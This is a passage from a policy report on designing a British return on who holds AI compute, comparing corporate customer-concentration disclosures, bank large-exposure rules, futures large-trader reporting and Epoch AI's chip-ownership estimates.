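A customer can drop off the list while its spending grows. Customer C accounted for 10% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, or about $258 million, and less than 10% in the third. But 10% of third-quarter revenue was $366 million, so Customer C could have spent 40% more and still fallen below the threshold. A return could prevent this by stating amounts as well as shares, and by keeping a recipient on the list for a few periods after it falls below the threshold.

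CoreWeave also discloses large customers' shares of the money it is owed. At the end of 2025, "Customer D" accounted for 11% of that money, although it had supplied less than 10% of the year's revenue. It may have paid slowly, or it may have been a new customer whose use had grown late in the year. The amount owed on a single date can show that kind of growth sooner than annual revenue can.

### The buyers behind Nvidia's customers

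Nvidia sells chips rather than computing time, so its accounts could show who is acquiring new capacity. But it sells much of its hardware to server makers and distributors, which resell it. Nvidia's *Segment Information* calls these companies direct customers, along with cloud companies and AI developers that buy directly from Nvidia. Indirect customers buy Nvidia products through a direct customer.

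One direct customer accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2026, or about $47.5 billion. That customer may not be the chips' final user, a caveat Fortune (2025) raised about two earlier unnamed buyers. It could be a server maker that doesn't use the chips itself.

A customer's share of revenue can also change quickly. EconoTimes' *One Direct Customer Accounted for 16% of Nvidia's Quarterly Sales* (2026) reports that three direct customers accounted for 16%, 15% and 13% of revenue in the six months to July 2026, but mentions only one, at 16%, for the second quarter of that period. If the 15% customer was below 10% in the second quarter, it must have been above 20% in the first. Such a drop might mean a big change in who was getting chips, or only that a cloud company had switched server makers.

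Nvidia partly makes up for this by describing some of its indirect customers. In mid-2025 it disclosed that two of them each accounted for more than 10% of its revenue, mainly by buying through its two largest direct customers, according to TechSpot. It also mentioned an AI research company that contributed a "meaningful" amount, but it named none of the three. Many server makers are based in Taiwan, and for the year to January 2026 Nvidia traced 76% of the data-centre revenue it had billed there to final customers in the United States and Europe.

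Nvidia also splits its data-centre revenue into sales to hyperscalers and sales to everyone else. In the quarter to October 2026, hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion of the $107.6 billion total, or 56%, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Epoch AI uses such disclosures to estimate who owns the world's chips.

These categories depend on Nvidia's definitions, which can change. Nvidia first reported hyperscale revenue of $37.9 billion for the quarter to April 2026, half of its data-centre total. Three months later, after a reclassification, it revised the figure to $43.1 billion, or 57% of the same total. If a regulator let providers change how they group recipients, it would also need them to restate their earlier returns, as Nvidia did.

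### What Oracle's backlog adds

A company's backlog is the revenue it expects from contracts it has already signed. Accountants call most of this "remaining performance obligations". A large customer can appear in the backlog years before it appears in revenue.

In June 2025 Oracle told investors that it had signed a cloud contract worth more than $30 billion a year, starting in its 2028 financial year, which begins in June 2027. At the time, $30 billion was about half of Oracle's annual revenue. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Oracle, Adding It Up*, points out that Oracle did not name the customer. A report based on revenue would not have included this contract for at least two years.

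Oracle's backlog was $638 billion at the end of May 2026, more than eight years of revenue at its latest quarterly rate. On an earlier call with investors, Oracle credited part of the backlog's growth to Meta and Nvidia, according to AllMind's *Q2 2026 Oracle Corp Earnings Call*. Tech Jack Solutions reports that a Bank of America analyst estimated OpenAI's share at more than half of the total, and that Oracle has not confirmed this.

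A backlog is a poor measure of how much compute a customer will get, because it multiplies annual payments by the length of the contract. A customer that pays $10 billion a year for ten years adds as much to the backlog as one that pays $50 billion a year for two. The chips may also not exist yet, so a backlog is better as a warning of shifts in control than as a measure of present control.

A company's current revenue can become more dependent on one customer while its future revenue becomes less so, as happened at CoreWeave in 2025. Microsoft's share of CoreWeave's revenue rose from the year before. According to *CoreWeave, Inc. Q3 FY2025 Earnings Call*, the largest customer's share of its backlog fell from about 85% to 35% during the year.

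### Why revenue share is not capacity share

Two customers may pay different prices for similar capacity. Google pays SpaceX more than twice as much per GPU as Anthropic does. Constellation Research's *CoreWeave Q2 stronger than expected, touts backlog* mentions that CoreWeave raised its prices by 25% in July 2026. A customer with an older fixed-price contract would account for a smaller share of CoreWeave's revenue than a new customer with the same chips.

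Some contracts also leave out the cost of the chips. Oracle says most of the growth in its backlog in the first half of 2026 came from AI contracts in which the customer either prepaid for the GPUs or supplied its own. A customer that supplies its own GPUs presumably pays Oracle only for housing and running them, so it would account for much less of Oracle's revenue than one that rents the same number.

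CoreWeave gave OpenAI $350 million of its own stock and subtracts the value of that stock from the revenue it records under their contract. OpenAI's share of CoreWeave's revenue is therefore slightly lower than its payments would suggest.

A customer can pay for a cluster long before the payment counts toward its reported share of the provider's revenue. CoreWeave, for example, counts customers' advances as revenue only as it provides the service. It received $2.1 billion in advances in the third quarter of 2026 and expected another $9 billion, according to *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026).

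CoreWeave's revenue is a better guide to how much capacity customers have reserved than to how much they use, because about 98% of it comes from customers with committed contracts, who typically have to pay whether or not they run the chips. This makes it useful to a regulator who wants to know who could use the compute.

A provider's use of its own chips brings in no revenue. Even if its AI laboratory is a separate subsidiary that pays for compute, the group removes that payment when it combines its accounts.

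Suppose a provider has 100,000 H100e on 31 December. Customer X got 35,000 of them on 1 July at a discount. Other customers had 50,000 all year, and the provider's own laboratory used the remaining 15,000.

| User | H100e on 31 December | Share of capacity | Price per H100e-hour | Hours billed per H100e | Revenue | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer X | 35,000 | 35% | $2.00 | 4,380 | $307 million | 20% |
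| Other customers | 50,000 | 50% | $2.80 | 8,760 | $1,226 million | 80% |
| Provider's laboratory | 15,000 | 15% | None | None | None | 0% |

If Customer X had paid the same price as everyone else, its share of revenue would have been 26%. If it had also had the chips all year, its share would have been 41%. That is more than its share of capacity because the laboratory's chips earn no revenue. The errors can partly cancel out, so a revenue share close to the capacity share isn't evidence that the method works.

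The next year's accounts would be misleading too. If nothing changed except that Customer X had its chips for the full twelve months, its share of revenue would rise from 20% to 33%. An official might think Customer X had just gained a lot of compute, when it had gained it the previous July.

### Cheap and public, but easy to outgrow

The 10% rule has advantages as a model for a return. It costs little because companies already know what they bill each customer. Anyone can read the results, and an outside auditor checks the annual accounts. Quarterly figures show changes sooner but are usually unaudited, as in Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2026). An audit also doesn't guarantee good records. CoreWeave's management concluded that its controls over disclosure were not effective at the end of 2025, partly because it had too few qualified accounting staff.

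The rule covers only companies with publicly traded shares or debt, a limit the British bill does not have. Private neoclouds such as Lambda and Crusoe have published nothing comparable to CoreWeave's reports, according to *CoreWeave SEC Filings, Annotated*. The terms of Anthropic's lease from SpaceX became public largely because SpaceX was preparing to sell shares. If it had stayed private, it could have kept the number of GPUs and the notice period secret.

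A more serious limit is that the 10% applies to the revenue of the whole company. CoreWeave earns nearly all its money from renting out compute, whereas a hyperscaler may also sell advertising, software or groceries. Suppose a hyperscaler has revenue of $400 billion a year and rents GPUs at the price Anthropic pays SpaceX, which is $15 billion a year for 325,000, or about $46,000 each. The largest customer it could have without reaching 10% would rent about:

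$40 billion ÷ $46,154 ≈ 867,000 GPUs

That is more than two and a half times as many as Anthropic rents from SpaceX. If the hyperscaler had two million such GPUs, this customer could rent 43% of them without appearing in the accounts. At the same price, a customer would reach 10% of CoreWeave's latest quarterly revenue with about 32,000 GPUs.

Revenue from advertising and groceries wouldn't affect the British return, which uses shares of compute. But if the prescribed proportion were 10%, a provider with five million H100e would still not have to list a customer with 499,000.

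## How banks and futures traders report large positions

British banks must report exposures that reach 10% of their capital. At a very large bank, that is an enormous sum, so banks must also report exposures above a fixed amount. The American futures regulator instead sets a number of contracts for each market, collects reports on traders who reach that number, and checks how much of the market the reports cover.

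### The failures behind the bank rules

An exposure is what a bank could lose if a client fails. It includes loans, guarantees and promises to lend. In 1984 large exposures to related borrowers brought down Johnson Matthey Bankers, the banking arm of a British precious metals company.

The chancellor, Nigel Lawson, gave the figures to the Commons the following June, according to Hansard (1985), the record of parliamentary debates. The bank had lost an estimated £248 million, almost twice the £130 million it had in capital, reserves and provisions. Its former parent company paid £50 million of the shortfall. The other £68 million was to come from a guarantee that the Bank of England shared equally with private banks and London gold dealers.

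Johnson Matthey Bankers had been sending returns to the Bank of England, but Lawson told MPs that the returns were persistently late and wrong. The Los Angeles Times' *Shock Waves Rock Financial Community* reports that officials began asking questions in the second half of 1983, about a year before the rescue. Lawson accepted that officials should have reacted sooner to the danger signals.

A review committee then recommended that a bank's exposure to one borrower, or to closely related borrowers, should not exceed 25% of its capital except in the most exceptional circumstances. Sir William Clark, a Conservative MP, objected that exposures to just four borrowers could still equal a bank's entire capital. Lawson replied that 25% was an upper guideline and that supervisors would step in long before then.

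The guideline might not have prevented another of the bank's risks. The Los Angeles Times reported that the bank's exposure to business with Nigeria had at one point reached $170 million, more than the bank's net worth. If that money had gone to many unrelated merchants, each loan could have been within the limit.

International rules took much longer. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for measuring and controlling large exposures* (2013), a consultation paper from a group of central banks and bank supervisors, also cited the Korean banking crisis of the late 1990s. In 2008 supervisors worried that several of the world's most important banks had bought large amounts of credit protection from the same insurer, AIG. The paper concluded that banks had not always added up their potential losses from a single client across all their operations.

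### What banks have to report

The Basel Committee's *LEX10 Definitions and application* defines a bank's exposure to a client, such as a loan, as large if it is worth at least 10% of the bank's Tier 1 capital. Tier 1 capital is mostly shareholders' money and retained profits, and it absorbs losses first. Banks must report every large exposure. The Basel Committee's *LEX20 Requirements* also limits exposure to any one client to 25% of Tier 1 capital, or 15% if the bank and the client are both among the world's most important banks.

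In 2013 the Basel Committee argued that the reporting threshold has to be well below the exposure limit to give supervisors early warning. It proposed 5%, which would have meant more warnings but more work for banks. Its *Final standard for measuring and controlling large exposures* (2014) set the threshold at 10%.

The Home Secretary could not set the reporting threshold for compute below a limit in this way, because the British bill sets no maximum share for a recipient.

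Copying the 10% threshold would also be a mistake, because it is a percentage of a bank's capital, not of its lending. A bank with £1 billion of Tier 1 capital and £20 billion of loans must report a loan of £100 million, which is 0.5% of its lending, and it could have up to 200 loans of that size. A compute provider that had to name recipients with at least 10% of its capacity could never name more than ten. A threshold as sensitive as this bank's would be about 0.5% of capacity.

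Britain adds a fixed sum. Under the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Large Exposures (CRR)*, the rules of the country's bank supervisor, banks must also report exposures of £260 million or more that fall short of 10% of their capital. The threshold is in effect the smaller of two amounts:

reporting threshold = the smaller of (10% × Tier 1 capital) and £260 million

| Tier 1 capital | 10% of capital | Smallest exposure the bank must report | Share of capital |
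|---|---|---|---|
| £500 million | £50 million | £50 million | 10% |
| £2.6 billion | £260 million | £260 million | 10% |
| £50 billion | £5 billion | £260 million | 0.52% |

If the reporting threshold were only the percentage, the largest of these banks could lend a client £4.9 billion without reaching it, and if it were only the fixed sum, the smallest could lend one client half its capital before reporting anything.

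A fixed amount would be just as useful in a compute return, but the British bill might not allow one, because it lets the Home Secretary prescribe proportions but not amounts. The Home Secretary could approximate one by setting lower proportions for larger providers. For example, to catch every recipient with more than 25,000 H100e, the Home Secretary would set the proportion at 25% for a provider with 100,000 H100e and 0.5% for one with five million.

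The Basel standard also requires banks to report their 20 largest exposures, regardless of how large those exposures are. In Britain this requirement applies to banks that use their own models to calculate credit risk. British banks must also report their ten largest exposures to other financial institutions and their ten largest to shadow banks, which do banking outside the regulated system.

If compute providers had to list their largest recipients, a provider with many medium-sized customers would have to name some of them even if none reached the threshold. A customer would also be less likely to drop out of the return just because the provider had grown, as Customer C did from CoreWeave's accounts. But a small provider's twentieth-largest customer may rent only a few servers, so a compute return would probably need a shorter list or a minimum size.

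The large-exposure rules require British banks to file at least twice a year. In practice they file every quarter, under the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Article 14 Format and Frequency of Reporting on Large Exposures*. A bank that exceeds the 25% limit must tell the supervisor without delay. Compute providers could likewise file regular returns and report very large changes immediately. The immediate notices would also reveal large changes that are reversed before the next return.

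These arrangements may change. The Prudential Regulation Authority's discussion paper *Future banking data* (2026) accepts that producing data can be costly for banks. According to FIN's *PRA invites views on improving regulatory reporting for banks*, the options include changing how often banks report and the thresholds that trigger reporting.

### Which borrowers count as one

The Basel standard requires banks to treat two clients as a single client if one controls the other, or if one's failure would probably cause the other to fail.

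Control is the simpler test. If one client has more than half of the votes in another, the bank must treat the first as controlling the second. The bank must also consider voting agreements, the power to appoint or remove most of the board, and contracts that give one company a controlling influence over another's management, for instance through a right to approve key decisions. In exceptional cases, a bank can try to persuade its supervisor that two such clients shouldn't be grouped together.

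British banks rely mainly on company accounts to identify connected clients. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Identification of groups of connected clients for large exposures purposes* (2025) tells them to group clients that appear in the same consolidated accounts, which combine the accounts of a parent company and its subsidiaries. According to the Authority's *Amendments to the Large Exposures Framework* (2025), one respondent to the consultation wanted a list of signs of control, but the regulator declined because it thought the definition in company law was enough for banks to judge each case.

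The test of economic dependence requires more judgement. At a minimum, the Basel standard makes banks consider whether:

- one client gets at least half of its yearly receipts from the other, or spends at least half of its yearly outgoings there
- one client has guaranteed so much of the other's debt that it would probably default if it had to pay
- one client sells much of its output to the other and could not easily find another buyer
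- both clients depend on the same source of money to repay their loans
- both clients get most of their funding from a source that they could not replace

The bank doesn't have to group the clients if it can show that one could survive the other's failure by finding new customers or funding in time.

A client can belong to more than one group. Suppose a bank has £1 billion of Tier 1 capital. It lends £60 million to company C, which depends on both A and B, and £50 million each to A and B, which are unconnected to each other. None of the three loans reaches 10% of capital, but A and C together owe £110 million, or 11%, and so do B and C. The bank therefore reports two large exposures that add up to £220 million, although it has lent only £160 million. If a compute return allowed overlapping groups, officials could not add up the groups' shares without counting some clients twice.

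Banks should check all their clients for control relationships, but they only have to investigate economic dependence between clients thoroughly when exposure to a single client exceeds 5% of capital. This threshold saves a lot of work on small loans, though a bank might miss three clients that each account for 4% of capital and would all fail together.

For compute, control is a better test than economic dependence, because a regulator wants to know which companies would act together, not which would fail together. SpaceX, for example, makes more than half its money from renting compute to Google and Anthropic. If half came from Anthropic alone, a bank that lent to both SpaceX and Anthropic would have to consider treating them as one client. Treating them as one recipient of compute would make little sense, because they are rivals. A regulator might still want the dependence recorded, since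 it affects how freely each company can act.

The British guidance on dependence tells banks to look for clients with the same owners or managers, even when none of them controls another. That instruction is worth copying because it would help with sister companies, which the Diffusion rule's definition of a company's total computing power left out.

The bank form also deals with a gap in the British bill. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Instructions for reporting on large exposures and concentration risk* (2025) require a bank to report a group as a single exposure under its parent's name and then list each member separately. If compute returns had used this form when SpaceX took over xAI, a provider that rented chips to xAI would have had to rename the group SpaceX, and a provider that rented to both would have had to merge the two entries. Officials could then have seen the change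 in control even though no chips had moved.

The bank must also identify each client by a unique code and use it consistently over time. For companies, this is normally the legal entity identifier, an international reference number. If CoreWeave used a code like this, it would remove the doubt about the customers it identifies by letter.

Banks sometimes can't tell who owes them money, for instance when they invest through a fund that holds other companies' debts. A bank should look through the fund and identify those companies. If it can't, British rules generally make it assign all such exposures to one imaginary "unknown client". The 25% limit applies to this client too, so the bank has a strong reason to find out who the real clients are.

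A compute provider that sells to resellers could do the same and report all the capacity whose final users it couldn't identify under a single "unknown recipient". The provider would have less reason than a bank to investigate, because it would have no limit to stay under. But an official who saw that the unknown recipient had 30% of a provider's chips would know to inspect that provider.

### Adding up a futures trader's positions

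A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something, such as corn, at a fixed price on a later date. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, wants to know whether a single trader controls a large part of a market. A compute regulator's main question is more like this one than like any that bank supervisors ask.

Every day, exchanges send the regulator, the CFTC, the total positions of each clearing member, a firm that settles trades with the exchange. These totals don't identify the traders. In a CFTC example, the customers of a fictional "Firm A" hold 2,450 corn contracts to buy and 1,810 to sell, but the contracts might belong to one trader or to hundreds. A trader who used several firms could also hold a large share of the market without standing out in any firm's total.

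Brokers and clearing members therefore file a second daily report, on large traders. The regulator sets a reporting level for each market, ranging from 25 contracts to more than 1,000. If a trader's position at a broker reaches that level in any one delivery month, the broker must report all the trader's positions there in that commodity, including small ones in other months. A compute return could follow the same principle. If a recipient were large enough to be listed for one site or one type of chip, the provider would report all the capacity that recipient has with it.

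Two forms establish who is behind an account. The broker files Form 102 when a new account reaches the reporting level, and the regulator may then make the trader complete the more detailed Form 40. Together they identify:

- the person who controls the trading
- the account owner's main business
- any link to other accounts through control or a financial interest
- whether the account belongs to another broker that is trading for its own customers

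The last of these questions would also help officials trace compute through resellers. Staff use the answers to work out whether a newly reported account belongs to a trader they already know, and if so, add its positions to that trader's total. The forms would suit compute well because a provider could give the basic facts about a new large recipient, and the recipient, which knows its own structure better, could supply the rest.

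A trader can hold a large position without being reported, because the level applies separately to what the trader holds at each broker. If the level were 100 contracts, a trader with 90 at each of five brokers would hold 450 in total, and none of the brokers would file a report. The regulator can demand information directly from a trader, and it considers this useful when someone trades through several firms, but it seldom does so. Requiring AI developers to report their own totals would close the same gap for compute, as in the Diffusion rule's exemption for small orders.

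The regulator also compares the brokers' reports with the exchanges' figures. If the large traders at a clearing member appear to hold more contracts than the member has in total, something must be wrong. The regulator makes inquiries if a member's total is many times the reporting level but the member reports few or no large traders. Brokers also face audits on their premises.

These checks work because the exchange produces its figures independently. The Bank of England had no such second source for Johnson Matthey Bankers and depended heavily on what that firm told it. Under the British bill, a compute provider would supply both its total capacity and its recipients' shares, so the figures in a false return could still agree with each other. Officials would need to compare the return with another source, such as chip makers' sales records, electricity meter readings or reports from the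 recipients.

### Choosing a reporting level by coverage

The regulator sets its reporting levels based on the number of open contracts in the market, the size of traders' positions and, for physical goods, how much is available to deliver. It doesn't base them on the percentage of a broker's business that counts as large. It can raise or lower a level to balance the information it gets against the burden of reporting.

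One measure of the result is coverage, the share of open contracts that the reports include. According to the CFTC's notes to its weekly market figures, the reports usually cover 70 to 90% of the open contracts in a market. A data note by the regulator's staff gives a slightly different figure of typically at least 80%, according to the CFTC. The formula is:

coverage = contracts held by traders at or above the level ÷ all open contracts

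The table shows how a regulator could use the formula to choose a level in an invented market with 100,000 open contracts. Every contract has a buyer and a seller, and the table counts only the buyers' side.

| Contracts per trader | Traders of this size | Contracts they hold | Traders reported if this is the level | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 5 | 30,000 | 5 | 30% |
| 2,000 | 10 | 20,000 | 15 | 50% |
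| 500 | 40 | 20,000 | 55 | 70% |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 155 | 80% |
| 10 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 2,155 | 100% |

A regulator that wanted 80% coverage would start with the largest traders and work down until their positions added up to 80,000 contracts. The smallest of these traders would hold 100 contracts, so the reporting level would be 100. A level of 500 would cover 70% with about a third as many traders. Covering the last 20% would require reports on another 2,000 traders with ten contracts each, which is hardly worth the trouble.

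This calculation requires the sizes of traders' positions, which a regulator may not know in advance. For new types of futures, the CFTC drew on experience to propose starting levels of 1,000 contracts for futures on individual shares and 200 for futures on small groups of shares (CFTC, 2002). It planned to review these levels after trading began to see whether coverage was adequate. The CFTC also reviews levels in older markets, and *Changes in Reporting Levels for Large Trader Reports* (2000) raised levels after one such review.

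The Home Secretary could do something similar. The first regulations could set a provisional proportion, perhaps a low one. Each return would state the provider's total capacity and the shares of its large recipients, so officials could add up the shares to see how much of the capacity they covered. If coverage was too low, officials could use the register of recipients, which includes customers below the threshold, to work out how far the proportion would have to fall.

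They should calculate coverage for all the providers together, because a single provider's coverage doesn't show whether a threshold suits the industry. At a threshold of 10%, a provider with twenty equal customers would list none of them and have 0% coverage, while a provider that rented 90% of its chips to one developer would list that developer and have 90% coverage.

The calculation also depends on how the form treats a provider's own use and its idle chips. Suppose a provider keeps 60% of its capacity for its own laboratory, and the laboratory doesn't count as a "recipient", a word the British bill leaves undefined. A return that named every customer would then cover at most 40% of the provider's capacity. Officials who didn't know this might keep lowering the proportion that triggers reporting and learn only about ever smaller customers.

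Coverage has another weakness for safety purposes, because a regulator that sees 80% of a very large fleet could still miss a customer with enough chips to train a dangerous model. It would make sense to set the proportion by coverage and add a fixed amount above which a provider must always name the recipient.

American law generally forbids the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) to disclose an individual trader's positions, but the CFTC publishes combined figures every week, only for markets with at least 20 traders at or above the reporting level. Britain may have fewer than 20 large recipients of compute, in which case a similar minimum would keep even the combined figures secret.

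### Where compute differs from loans and contracts

A corn futures contract is the same size at every broker, and banks measure loans in money and have auditors check their accounts. Compute has no settled unit, so a customer's share of a provider's compute can depend on whether the provider counts chips or H100 equivalents (H100e).

Even bank exposures were hard for supervisors to compare at first. The Basel Committee's first guidance on them, issued in 1991, didn't explain how banks should measure exposures or group clients. When the Committee later surveyed its members' rules, it found material differences in how they calculated an exposure's value. Banks now have to report some figures both before and after subtracting the effect of collateral and guarantees. Compute providers could similarly report each recipient's share in two units, such as H100e and memory, until regulators agreed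 on one.

More fundamentally, the rules differ in purpose. Bank supervisors want to know whether a lender could survive a client's default, so they measure the loan against the lender's capital. A £50 million loan can threaten a small bank even if the borrower has no influence over anything else. A compute regulator is concerned with what a customer could do with the chips, so their number matters more than the customer's share of the provider's capacity. A customer with 2% of a hyperscaler's chips may be able to train one of the world's largest models, even though a customer with 40% of a tiny provider's chips may be harmless.

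Bank thresholds can also miss a company that borrows a very large total from many lenders. A company that borrowed £250 million from each of ten big banks would owe £2.5 billion. Each loan would be below £260 million and could be well below 10% of the bank's capital, so the company might not appear on any of the ten banks' returns unless it was among a bank's 20 largest clients. This gap is acceptable if the aim is to protect each bank, but it would be a serious failure in a system meant to find out who controls compute.

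The futures regulator's approach is therefore the better model for choosing whom to report, and the bank rules are more useful for grouping companies and designing the form. Exchanges record every open futures contract, so the futures regulator knows the size of the whole market each day and can tell how much its reports have missed. But no exchange records every AI chip, so a British official could calculate coverage only for the providers that filed returns, and would need an outside estimate of how much compute the others had.

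## Epoch AI's estimates of who owns and who uses AI chips

The fullest public estimates of who owns and who uses the world's AI compute come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* and a companion dataset on users. Epoch can't demand information from anyone, so it works from company accounts, analysts' reports, statements about electricity and satellite images of data centres. Its estimates show which companies own most of the chips, but not how Google divides its chips between its laboratory and its customers, and they would miss many changes from one quarter to the next.

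### From a chip maker's revenue to a chip's owner

The first step is to work out how many chips each maker has sold. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, this comes mainly from the maker's revenue and the average price of each type of chip. AMD, which competes with Nvidia, disclosed $390 million of sales in 2025 of a chip designed for the Chinese market. At an average price of $12,000, that makes:

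$390 million ÷ $12,000 = 32,500 chips

The second step is to assign the chips to owners. Google's TPUs go to Google and Amazon's Trainium chips go to Amazon, because neither seems to have had outside owners before 2026. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign because Nvidia doesn't publish a list of final customers. It has said several times that the largest cloud companies account for about half of its data-centre revenue, and analysts have estimated each company's share. They attribute about 19% of Nvidia's total revenue in 2024 to Microsoft. Data centres supplied about 88% of that total, so Microsoft's share of data-centre revenue was a little over 21%.

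Epoch AI then compares these shares with what each company spent on buildings and equipment. Analysts attributed about 11% of Nvidia's 2024 data-centre revenue to Meta. The same share in 2025 would mean that Meta spent a smaller part of its budget on Nvidia's chips than the year before, which seems unlikely for a company investing so heavily in AI. Epoch AI therefore estimates Meta's 2025 share at about 13%.

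Large buyers also pay perhaps 5 to 10% less per chip, so they get more chips than their share of revenue suggests. If they make up a share h of the market and get a discount d, the adjustment is:

(1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

With half the market and a 10% discount, this comes to 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, so the discount adds at most about 6% to their chips.

Estimating CoreWeave's fleet takes less guesswork because the company publishes figures on it. In 2024 it added 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts, or 1,472 watts per GPU. For 2025 it reported only megawatts, which Epoch AI's researchers converted into chips. They estimate that CoreWeave owned about 852,000 H100e at the end of 2025, including chips waiting for a data centre. At typical rental prices, the chips in use would have earned about $4.9 billion that year, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

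The last step is a simulation in which each uncertain input has a range instead of a single value. For example, Meta's share of AMD's main AI chips in 2025 could be from about 30% to 60%. A computer picks a random value from each range, calculates how many chips each company has, and repeats this thousands of times. The median result becomes the published estimate, and the middle 90% of results form the 90% interval.

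The interval covers only the uncertainties included in the model. It doesn't account for mistakes such as counting the same chips twice, which happened with Oracle.

### Five owners with 71%

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google alone had about 5 million H100 equivalents, a quarter of the total. Almost 4 million of that was in TPUs. Chinese companies together had just over 5% of the world total, not counting smuggled chips.

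An April 2026 post by Epoch AI gave lower figures for the five companies, about two-thirds at the end of 2025 and about 60% at the start of 2024. The Oracle mistake probably explains the difference. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), a correction on 15 April removed Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category, where they had appeared a second time. They had inflated the world total by about a million H100e, or 5%. If the correct total is 20 million, the five companies own 14.2 million. Dividing by the inflated total gives:

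14.2 million ÷ 21 million ≈ 68%

That is close to the two-thirds in the post.

At the end of November 2026, the ownership shares still stopped at the fourth quarter of 2025, although Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists an update to the sales data on 24 November. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 2 million H100e of them in the third quarter of 2026, equal to more than half of Google's whole TPU fleet at the end of 2025. Some of these may belong to Anthropic, which has ordered $21 billion of TPUs that it will own. Google's share could therefore be well above or below one-quarter by now.

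In October, Epoch AI also began publishing estimates of chip imports based on customs records. It estimates that since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. These figures show which countries the chips are in but not who owns them. Epoch AI's ownership data do not show where the chips are, so the Home Secretary could not use them to work out any company's share of the compute in Britain.

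### Is a rise of eight points real?

A rise of eight points over seven quarters averages only about 1.1 points a quarter. Epoch AI does not publish an uncertainty interval for the five companies' combined share, but the table shows how far the 71% would move if particular inputs were wrong. It assumes a world total of 20 million H100e, 13 million of it from Nvidia chips.

| If this were true at the end of 2025 | The five companies' share would be |
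|---|---|
| The published estimates are right | 71.0% |
| Google has 4.25 million H100e, the low end of its interval | 69.9% |
| Google has 5.85 million H100e, the high end | 72.2% |
| Amazon has 2.5 million Trainium2 chips instead of 1.4 million | 72.0% |
| The five own 5 points less of Nvidia's chips | 67.8% |
| The five own 5 points more of Nvidia's chips | 74.3% |

The Amazon row shows an actual error in Epoch AI's estimate, which was about 2.5 million chips until March 2026, when new figures from Amazon lowered it to 1.4 million, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for its sales data.

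Each of these errors would change the share by about as much as it typically rises in a quarter, or more, so nobody could tell from these data whether the five companies' share rose or fell in a particular quarter.

The full eight-point rise is more believable, because an error that affects both dates in the same direction mostly cancels out. Counting Oracle's chips twice lowered the early figure by about three points and the later one by about four, so correcting this hardly changed the rise. The Trainium2 error would not have cancelled out, since it mainly affected the later date. The early figure is also less reliable, because it includes chips bought in 2023 and Epoch AI had to project the analysts' later estimates back to that year. Still, the errors would have to add up to eight points in one direction to remove the rise, so the five companies' share probably did grow, though perhaps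 by noticeably more or less than eight points.

### How much each developer uses

OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use, so estimating their compute requires a different method. OpenAI has disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that this figure most likely refers to the power of the computing equipment rather than of whole buildings. It also assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year were the same mix that Nvidia sold to everyone else. These assumptions give an estimate of 1.74 million H100e.

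A second method divides OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing by typical prices, and gives 1.64 million. The two methods agreed less well a year earlier, giving 384,000 and 506,000 for the end of 2024, a gap of about a third.

Anthropic has not disclosed its power capacity, so Epoch AI's estimate relies mainly on a leaked OpenAI memo to investors that put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts. Epoch AI allows for a larger error because OpenAI had an interest in making its rival look small.

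For Google DeepMind the calculation starts from the chips that Google owns:

4.98 million H100e × 69% in operation × 46% for DeepMind ≈ 1.58 million

The 69% figure allows for the time it takes to install new chips. The 46% figure is largely a guess. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's AI compute goes to its cloud business, but some of that half runs DeepMind's models for business customers. The calculation attributes 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half to DeepMind.

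Meta's figure depends on a similar guess that its superintelligence laboratory gets about half the chips and its systems for recommending posts and advertisements get most of the rest. The documentation calls this guess "pretty rough" and "vibe-sy". SpaceXAI's (formerly xAI's) figure is much easier to estimate because SpaceX has published the number of chips at its two Memphis sites, and satellite images help date each expansion.

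Epoch AI published these results in September 2026:

| Developer | H100e used, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips and a guessed split |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | A rival's memo |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips and a guessed split |
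| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Chip counts at its data centres |

The top of Epoch AI's interval for DeepMind is two and a half times the bottom, compared with only about 1.3 times for SpaceXAI, whose parent company discloses far more.

### Which shifts the data can establish

OpenAI's compute grew seventeenfold in two years, from about 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023. Even at the bottom of the interval for 2025, the growth would be twelvefold.

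It is unclear whether OpenAI or DeepMind had more compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's median estimate is higher, but DeepMind's interval extends well above and below OpenAI's. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, there is roughly a 60% chance that OpenAI had more.

Anthropic's interval overlaps OpenAI's, but Epoch AI is almost certain that OpenAI had more compute, partly because it had raised about 50% more money. Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was also only about 42% of OpenAI's. The gap may be closing. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates that OpenAI's spending is only tripling each year. Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure was almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

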